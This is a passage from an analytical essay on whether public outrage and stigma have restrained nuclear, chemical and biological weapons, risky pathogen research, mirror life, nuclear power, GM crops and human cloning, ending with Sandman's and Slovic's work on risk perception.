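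Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave the main credit for moving the president toward a test ban treaty to the protest groups Women Strike for Peace and SANE, and to the chemist Linus Pauling. His account deserves weight because he witnessed the decisions firsthand and had no need to flatter protesters. It seems that protest made a ban attractive to politicians, while the missile crisis and the compromise on inspections explain why they agreed on one in 1963.

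The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The American protest movement shrank once there was less fallout in milk, although the weapons kept improving.

### The neutron bomb

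In June 1977 the *Washington Post* revealed that the United States was preparing to produce a warhead that would kill more by radiation and less by blast than an ordinary nuclear weapon of the same power. The idea had come from Samuel Cohen, the physicist who had failed to interest Washington in nuclear weapons for Vietnam. The warhead was meant to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany while destroying less of the surrounding country.

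Opponents of the neutron bomb said it killed people and left buildings standing, and some called it the perfect capitalist weapon. Egon Bahr, a leading figure in West Germany's governing party, called it a symbol of the perversion of human thinking. More than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it. The Soviet Union, whose tank crews were the intended target, ran an expensive propaganda campaign to encourage the protests, though many people were sincerely horrified regardless of the campaign.

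President Carter did not want to produce the warhead unless European allies publicly agreed to accept it. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, faced a revolt in his own party and refused to let West Germany be the only country on the European mainland to accept it. Diplomats had almost completed a compromise when Carter backed out, and on April 7, 1978, he announced he was deferring production. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later wrote that Carter did not want to be remembered for a bomb that killed people and spared buildings.

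Protest therefore seems to have made the weapon politically risky for European politicians to accept and strengthened the president's own distaste for it. But the outcome also depended on the president having that distaste and on no member of the alliance wanting to commit first. Ronald Reagan, who had no such qualms, ordered production in 1981. The finished warheads stayed in the United States, and the military retired them about a decade later. In 1983 much larger protests failed to keep new American missiles out of West Germany, where the government was determined to accept them.

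The campaign also left in place about 7,000 other American nuclear warheads in Europe, many of which would have killed more civilians. Tannenwald warns that a taboo on one kind of weapon can draw attention away from others, and something similar may have happened here. The idea of killing people while sparing buildings made the neutron bomb repellent, but it had little to do with how many people would die.

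### What the public says in surveys

If the public regarded nuclear weapons as taboo, people's views on using them should not shift easily when the advantages and drawbacks change, as the Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) points out.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this on a national sample of several hundred Americans. Participants read a fictional news report that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When the report gave both options a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of participants preferred the nuclear strike. The share was about half when the report gave the conventional strike only a 45 percent chance. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent for nuclear attacks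 on the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

Sagan and Valentino then tested a harder case, similar to the choice over Japan in 1945, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran and choose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. Asked whether they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike, about 59 percent said yes at either death toll.

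Public support for nuclear use extends beyond the United States. In a 2022 study, Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that majorities in the United States, Britain, France and Israel would support a nuclear strike when it was the most effective option, although support fell when many civilians would die. The finding doesn't show how people would react if another country used nuclear weapons. Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in a 1950 American strategy document that the public at home would support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that there would be more doubts abroad, especially in Western Europe. In a separate article, he argues that the nuclear taboo is a myth, citing surveys that found majority or near-majority support for nuclear use in some circumstances in five countries, including China.

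Critics have challenged the experiments' method more than the numbers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. The scenarios also tell people what each option will achieve, which no president could know. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found less support for the strike when people first considered the laws of war. A real decision would probably set off a loud argument about those laws. In *Nuclear Shibboleths*, Goddard and Larkin (2025) describe the evidence for weak moral constraints on the public as impressive but contested. They argue that researchers have wrongly treated the question as a choice between rational calculation and moral norms, when each can restrain leaders in several ways.

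### Why leaders may be more reluctant than the public

Even if the surveys are right about the public, leaders could still be under a taboo. Voters do not choose the targets, and most have never thought about the question before being surveyed. Presidents and their advisers are briefed for years on what nuclear weapons do, and they may have absorbed a stronger norm against using them from colleagues and allies. Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War wargames in which American officials and experts acted out crises, and found the players much more reluctant to use the bomb than survey respondents are. But their reasons may not have been moral, since they also worried about retaliation.

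A leader can also feel restrained by a divided public. In 1958 Eisenhower complained that half of American opinion and as much as two thirds of world opinion opposed his nuclear policy. He could not expect the country to unite behind him, and he had to consider the allies whose bases he needed. The strongest protesters matter more to a leader in this position than the average survey answer does.

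However, this makes restraint depend on a few people. If the public would approve of a strike that worked, a leader who does not share the taboo has less to fear at home than Nixon had in 1969. The surveys therefore suggest that restraint is more fragile than eighty years without nuclear war make it seem, though they do not show that it never existed.

### A treaty against possession

Most campaigns to stigmatize nuclear weapons have focused on testing or use. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017, is an attempt to stigmatize having them at all. Its supporters modeled it partly on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the treaty as the result of a decade-long campaign by non-nuclear states, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and other groups to publicize what nuclear weapons do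 to people.

The treaty took effect in 2021. Its members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A country that already has them can join if it agrees to give them up. According to the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), it has 60 days to submit a plan for eliminating its weapons program irreversibly and under verification.

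None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty banning them, and neither has any country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. The treaty had 75 members when its first review conference opened in New York on November 30, 2026, and another 26 countries had signed without ratifying, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Germany told the members in 2022 that joining would conflict with its place in NATO. The Arms Control Association also notes that Japan did not even send an observer to the March 2025 meeting, despite strong pressure at home after its atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize.

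The review conference ended on December 4 with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy and expressed alarm at growing reliance on it, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Members adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They also agreed to set up an international system to help victims of nuclear use and testing but did not settle how to pay for it in the long term, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

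About 38 percent of eligible countries have now joined, which is past Finnemore and Sikkink's rough tipping point of one third. But the states with nuclear weapons matter most to this norm. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that the number is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

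Supporters can reply that stigma takes decades to work, and that it also works through money and reputation. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Such sales are unlikely to do much harm to arms makers whose customers are governments. Critics of the treaty raise the more serious objection that public shame can pressure a government in Berlin or London much more easily than one in Moscow or Pyongyang. If only democracies gave in, the least accountable governments would be left with nuclear weapons.

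### Restraint at each stage

The case that stigma restrained nuclear weapons is strongest for decisions about whether to use them. Deterrence explains why the superpowers did not attack each other, but not as well why they accepted defeat by countries that could not hit back. Private complaints from leaders who disliked the stigma are good evidence that it made the bomb politically harder to use. It is harder to tell whether these leaders faced a taboo or just a tradition that they might have broken in a more desperate war.

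Moral stigma has a mixed record of restraining the deployment of nuclear weapons. Protest helped keep the neutron bomb out of Europe. But the United States withdrew most of its other warheads from Europe after 1991, when the Soviet threat was collapsing and Washington had little reason to keep them there.

Countries have kept or given up nuclear weapons mainly for reasons of security and politics. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to its present size largely because the Cold War ended. South Africa dismantled its six bombs as the Cold War faded and apartheid neared its end. Stigma may have mattered more in Sweden, which had a serious weapons program in the 1950s and gave it up in the 1960s after a long public argument. Women in the governing party were among the leading opponents. But Swedish officers also doubted that a few bombs were worth the money,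 and the government expected some protection from the United States.

Stigma has restrained research and development least. The test ban made experiments less convenient but did not stop governments from designing new warheads. Public outrage could not have slowed the first atomic bomb, because the American government developed it in secret. Almost everyone outside the project learned that it existed when the president announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

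## What did stigma do to biological and chemical weapons?

Chemical and biological weapons were stigmatized before nuclear weapons existed, and nearly every country has promised not to possess them. Inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons ban but not the biological weapons ban, and this has made a great difference.

### How gas became a taboo

In April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the opposing trenches. Both sides were soon using gas. By the end of the First World War, it had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million, though artillery killed far more. Germany argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces with shells.

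Miller uses chemical weapons as an example of public horror leading to a ban. The political scientist Richard Price thinks the ban owed at least as much to luck. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald traced the ban to an 1899 conference at The Hague, where delegates prohibited shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and the delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban was unimportant.

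After the First World War, the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so in Britain and the United States both exaggerated what future gas weapons would do. Opponents of gas warfare spread the same frightening stories, and for some time nobody contradicted either side. The lobbying backfired because the frightened public wanted gas banned. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed an absolute ban. The other delegates accepted it because they thought it only repeated earlier bans and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological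 weapons in war.

Price and Tannenwald conclude that the taboo does not simply reflect how cruel gas is. This persuasively explains why governments singled out gas and not shrapnel. But the Hague conference also banned dropping explosives from balloons, and that ban did not prevent the bombing of cities forty years later. An early ban that nobody took seriously was evidently not enough to create a taboo. It probably helped the gas taboo that armies could fight without gas more easily than without bombers. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price stressed that the public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

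The Geneva Protocol left countries free to make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy used it first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. In the Senate debate of the 1920s, David Reed of Pennsylvania argued that the ban would force American soldiers to bayonet their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour". Later governments that used gas did not dare to call it humane, and Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

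### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Nearly everyone expected gas in the Second World War. Britain issued gas masks to its whole population, yet the armies in Europe did not use gas against each other. Historians generally give three reasons: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it.

Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma also contributed to the military's neglect of gas and to the fear of retaliation. Officers had neglected gas partly because they disliked it and doubted that politicians would ever let them use it. Fear of retaliation did not stop either side from burning the other's cities, so Price and Tannenwald think something must have made gas seem like a special threshold.

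The best example for those who credit stigma with preventing the use of gas is the war in the Pacific. Japan could not have retaliated on a similar scale, and gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. But President Roosevelt had declared in 1943 that civilized opinion had outlawed gas and that the United States would not use it first, and it never did. The restraint might not have lasted, since American planners were considering gas for the invasion of Japan when the war ended.

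The evidence from other countries fits deterrence better. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, partly because Germany would respond with gas of its own. Japan used gas in China, whose army could not retaliate in kind. Moral revulsion can hardly explain why the German government held back its chemical weapons, since it was murdering civilians in gas chambers.

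### Iraq and Syria

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian troops for much of the 1980–88 war, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them in Halabja. It admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against chemical weapons and pleaded self-defense. Its foreign minister told reporters that they came from "a civilized continent" and might see the matter differently. Italy had justified gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s by calling them uncivilized. Price and Tannenwald see a pattern in which the taboo protected people whom powerful countries regarded as their equals much better than it protected anyone else.

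Iraq also escaped serious punishment. Many governments wanted Iraq to hold off Iran, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without imposing any penalty. Some governments did begin to coordinate export controls on the ingredients, which Iraq had been buying from Western companies.

The reaction was much stronger in August 2013, when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Price (2013) pointed out in *The World's Red Line* that gas had provoked foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned possession as well as use since 1997, and surrendered about 1,300 tons of chemicals. In a blog post that autumn, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo, because most of the world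 had condemned it and both sides in the war denied responsibility.

Later events made this look too hopeful. The Syrian government kept some of its chemical weapons, attacked towns with chlorine for years, and used sarin again in 2017. If every condemned violation strengthens a taboo, it is hard to see what would count as evidence that the taboo was failing. The government's denials show that it expected consequences if it was caught, but these were evidently too weak to stop it.

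The stigma has done more to reduce stockpiles. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last chemical weapons declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The end of the Cold War had made these weapons easier to give up by the time governments agreed to destroy them. Undeclared weapons remain. In 2018, less than a year after inspectors certified that Russia's declared stockpile was gone, Russian operatives used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in England.

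### Nixon's renunciation

On March 13, 1968, a military jet sprayed nerve agent in a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and over the next few days about 6,000 sheep on nearby ranches sickened or died. The Army paid the ranchers without formally accepting blame. In 1969 Americans learned that the Army planned to send old gas weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. That July, nerve gas leaked at an American base on Okinawa.

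According to the Nixon Foundation (2012), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition opposing any further development of biological warfare. Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and the two discussed the question after running into each other at an airport. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons entirely, and he later extended the decision to toxins.

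Nixon ended the germ weapons program just as 25 years of work had succeeded, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, although the government's stated reasons included the weapons' unpredictability. Meselson argued that this success was the problem. The United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from germs, whereas a cheap weapon of mass killing could make much weaker countries dangerous. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon reasoned that the United States would never use germs and could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

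Nixon treated chemical and biological weapons differently, which makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of public disgust from that of military judgment. The sheep, the trains and the leak all involved chemical weapons, yet he kept the nerve gas and promised only not to use it first. He also exempted the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Generals wanted nerve gas to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, but few thought they needed biological weapons. Public anger probably forced the White House to review both programs and made the announcement popular during an unpopular war, but military usefulness seems to have decided which weapon Nixon gave up.

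In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors.

### The secret Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and after signing the convention it secretly enlarged the program. Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, did much of the new work. By some estimates, as many as 60,000 people worked in the program at its height in the 1980s.

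In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. Meselson himself found the official story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that showed the anthrax had come through the air from the plant. Western governments understood the program's scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

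Miller expects people to report colleagues and relatives who do stigmatized work. This failed badly in the Soviet program, which tens of thousands of people kept going for more than 15 years. Their neighbors thought they made vaccines. Anyone who objected had no free newspaper to tell and could expect prison for telling a foreigner. Some of the staff also believed they were defending their country. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about giving up their own weapons.

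The Biological Weapons Convention gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to hide their weapons program, and without inspections they could. Stigma did not cause them to build the weapons, and the program might have grown just as large without a treaty. But the secrecy added to the danger, since doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat anthrax without knowing where it came from. Inspectors might not have found everything, because a factory for germ weapons can look much like one for vaccines. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

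### Research on dangerous pathogens

Virologists who alter dangerous viruses are usually trying to prevent disease, which makes their work harder to condemn than a weapons program. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, changed H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. The *New York Times* published an editorial titled "An Engineered Doomsday".

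Flu researchers around the world announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 that ended up lasting about a year. Meanwhile, the board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both were published in full. The pause gave governments time to write new rules for funding, but most flu researchers still regarded the work as legitimate.

Accidents in 2014 renewed the pressure. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. That October the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, says that many papers appeared as soon as the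 pause ended, as if work had continued in the background.

The Covid-19 pandemic turned a specialist dispute over "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, into a matter of public anger. Many people came to believe that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and "gain-of-function" became an accusation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on "dangerous" research of this kind. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that with the order "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk.'" NIH began suspending projects, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the government had missed its deadlines for issuing the new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

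The policy finally appeared on July 28, 2026. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that it covers work that could seriously harm society and is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, making vaccines less effective against it, and recreating an extinct one. Scientists and their institutions first judge whether a project might qualify, and a new independent board reviews the difficult cases.

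According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency has already flagged stay paused until it sets its own detailed requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until November 2026, to publish their guidance.

Public anger therefore seems to have helped bring about a ban after more than a decade of expert argument had failed to. But the ban covers only federal money, so privately funded laboratories can continue for now, although CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will consider rules for private research too. Foreign governments can also fund their own experiments. Microbiologists object that the policy's categories are so broad that it will impede preparations for future outbreaks. Much of the political support for this ban also depends on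 how Covid-19 began, although the case for a ban does not. The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) describes the policy as targeting research that the administration says caused the pandemic, a claim that scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute.

### Mirror life, a warning without much outrage

Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have the two reversed. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it is ten to thirty years away.

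In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists warned that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognize the bacteria and that the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack them. Escaped mirror bacteria might then spread without limit through people, animals, crops and oceans. The group published a 299-page technical report and asked other scientists to look for mistakes in it.

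Katarzyna Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell herself, as part of a team that won about $4 million in grants in 2019. She told Zadeh that she changed her mind very gradually, and that nobody had come to her and said the work would kill everyone. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that some of the early research on the danger began after a biosecurity staff member at the foundation Open Philanthropy suggested looking into it.

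Scientists and institutions responded quickly. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call to prevent the creation of mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The public hardly reacted. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry, but there wasn't one. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), public concern has grown significantly since the warning. But when a speaker polled the audience at a mirror life session of a large synthetic biology conference in October 2025, most people had heard of mirror life only briefly or not at all.

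The case of mirror life is good evidence that scientists can turn against a line of research without anyone shaming them, but it was an unusually easy case. Mirror life had no customers, few careers depended on it, and chemists can develop drugs from mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell. Flu researchers, by contrast, would have had to give up experiments they were already doing and believed would save lives.

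Not all biologists accept the warning. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas thinks mirror bacteria would struggle to find food and compete with natural ones, and he worries about blocking useful research so far in advance. Speakers at a September 2025 workshop disagreed about the threat and said that much of the evidence needed to judge it was missing, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Ellington told Zadeh that he likes and respects many of the scientists raising the alarm. Such courtesy has been rarer in the dispute over gain-of-function research.

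The agreement will be harder to keep as the technology gets closer. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, which could be useful for producing drugs. Some scientists want to prohibit this step because it would make a mirror cell much easier to create, but Zhu has warned against hasty bans. Lentzos thinks a halt needs "something with teeth", and she would look to the funders and academic publishers on whom scientific careers depend. She said this would at least stop legitimate research.

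## Which civilian technologies has outrage held back, and were they the dangerous ones?

Outrage has also held back civilian technologies meant to produce electricity, food or children, whose dangers are more disputed than those of nerve gas or nuclear weapons. Some of these technologies might have saved more lives than they took. The best-known cases are nuclear power, genetically modified crops, human cloning and gene-edited babies. Other factors, such as high costs or a lack of customers, could also explain why each was held back.

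### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped, and researchers have not traced any deaths to it. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, had opened 12 days earlier, and officials added to the panic by calling for an evacuation based on a mistaken radiation reading. American utilities canceled nearly 100 reactor orders, and nobody in the country started building a new reactor for about thirty years.

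The American nuclear industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, notes that construction starts around the world had been falling since 1977. The oil crisis of 1973–74 had pushed up interest rates, which hurt nuclear power badly because most of a reactor's cost comes before it produces any electricity. Customers had also begun to save energy. Csereklyei compared 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and found that Three Mile Island had no measurable worldwide effect on reactor construction, whereas Chernobyl did. She found no significant effect of interest rates either, so her results don't prove that cost caused the decline.

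A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, and fallout drifted over much of Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy shut all four of its plants. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedes in the areas with the most fallout became more opposed to nuclear power and more likely to vote for the Green Party.

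Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that about 20 new reactors a year came into service in the 15 years before the accident, but only four a year five years after it. This comparison exaggerates the accident's effect, because construction on most of the reactors missing in 1991 would have had to start before 1986. Construction costs and slower growth in electricity use also contributed to the decline, according to the article. In 1974 American officials expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have met average demand that year.

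In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl came mainly in democracies. They argue that the fossil fuel industry took advantage of public fear. Its donations to American politicians rose after the accident, and members of Congress who received more of them voted against nuclear power more often, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against nuclear power much more than their colleagues did, but showed no greater interest in other questions of public safety. These are correlations, but they suggest that outrage is more effective when a powerful rival industry stands to gain from it.

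Reactor building shifted toward Asia, especially China, which had about half of the reactors begun between 2008 and 2016. In the democracies, old reactors ran past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants are more likely to have accidents. Opposition may have made other reactors safer, since American reactors that waited longer for an operating license later had fewer minor safety incidents than similar reactors of the same age. Some countries have since changed their minds. Finland began a new reactor in 2005, and Belgium repealed its 2003 decision to give up nuclear power in 2025.

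### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. That autumn the first large shipments of American genetically modified (GM) soybeans reached Europe, mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell them apart. GM crops had nothing to do with BSE, but many Europeans no longer believed officials who said their food was safe. British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods", and protesters tore up trial fields.

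Supermarkets reacted before most governments did. By 1999 the big British chains were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products. They gave up a legal product that their customers found repellent, which is close to what Miller hopes will happen with AI. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, and since 2015 it has let member countries ban farmers from growing approved ones. More than half have done so. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

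Europe still imports millions of tons of GM soybeans a year to feed livestock. Planting and research expanded in the Americas instead. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, complaining that too few Europeans accepted the technology.

Europeans also had little to gain from GM crops. Early varieties saved farmers labor or pesticide but did not make food noticeably cheaper or tastier, and Europe already grew plenty. Weak demand can explain why shoppers did not ask for GM food, but not why they objected to it so strongly that stores advertised its absence.

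### Cloned and gene-edited babies

The outrage over human cloning began without an accident or a victim. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult, and people immediately imagined copies of human beings. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks, and dozens of countries later banned it. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Scientists kept cloning animals, including prize cattle, pets and, in China, monkeys.

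Human cloning might have remained rare even if nobody had objected. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after. Anyone who tried it in humans would have needed many women willing to risk miscarriages or a sick baby, and most infertile couples had better options. Congress never banned human cloning, so privately funded attempts stayed legal in much of the United States, yet nobody is known to have succeeded. The reason could be a lack of demand or a stigma strong enough to deter people without a law.

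Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost immediately. His university dismissed him, a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who had announced similar plans, did not go ahead with them.

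Demand for edited babies was weak too, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos. Many countries had also banned such editing well before 2018. But the research may be moving to private companies. Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

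| | Trigger | Who acted | What stopped | Where the work moved | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Accidents in 1979 and 1986 | Voters, regulators, utilities | Most new reactors in Western democracies | Asia, and fossil fuel plants | High costs, slower growth in demand |
| GM crops in Europe | Unlabeled imports soon after the BSE scandal | Supermarkets, then governments | Most planting, and most sales to shoppers | The Americas | Little benefit to shoppers |
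| Human cloning | News of Dolly | Governments | Serious attempts to clone a baby | Animals | Poor success rate, few customers |
| Heritable gene editing | He's announcement | Scientists, Chinese authorities | Known plans for more births | Private start-ups | Embryo testing, earlier bans |

Outrage succeeded most completely against cloning and gene-editing babies, which had hardly any paying customers. It stopped the deployment of nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops in some countries, but large industries wanted to sell them, and research and sales continued in others.

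### Does outrage follow danger?

The public had good reason to fear human cloning and gene-edited babies, because a doctor who attempted either would have been taking a serious risk with a child's health for little benefit. But in 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on GM foods and found no sign that those on the market were less safe to eat than ordinary foods. Nuclear power also appears to cause fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, even counting the cancers expected from Chernobyl.

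Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, gave an influential explanation of why public alarm and danger so often differ. Sandman (1987), in *Risk Communication*, compared toxic waste sites with radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Radon almost certainly killed more Americans each year than all the sites on the government's priority list, yet millions of people who worried about toxic waste never tested their homes for radon. He proposed the formula

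risk = hazard + outrage.

Hazard is the number of deaths to expect each year, which is what experts usually mean by risk. Outrage is everything else that makes people take a risk seriously. Sandman's term is broader than moral outrage, since someone can dread cancer without blaming anybody for it. The formula expresses the idea that experts and the public mean different things by risk. It is not meant for calculation, because outrage has no unit.

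According to Sandman, people feel more outrage about a risk that someone imposes on them than about one they choose. He compared being pushed down a mountain on slippery sticks with going skiing. Outrage is also greater when the risk is unfamiliar, as with a high-tech plant compared to a jar of peanut butter, and when others get the benefits. Some ways of dying, such as cancer, arouse more dread than others. Deaths that come all at once also cause more outrage. Suppose one hazard kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, and another has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 in the next decade. Each kills 50 people a year on average, but Sandman thought the public would probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

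Sandman (1994), in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2. At that level, differences in harm would account for only 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the differences in concern. The figure is rough and applies to environmental risks, but if it is close, campaigners can learn very little about which technology is most dangerous from how angry the public is.

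The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether they were new, voluntary or likely to kill many people at once. Two dimensions explained most of the variation in the ratings. The first, dread, covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair. The second, which Slovic called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming.

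The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Csereklyei notes that Slovic traced anxiety about nuclear power partly to its association with nuclear weapons. The stigma of the bomb may therefore have spread to a source of electricity that kills far fewer people than coal.

### How alarm feeds on itself

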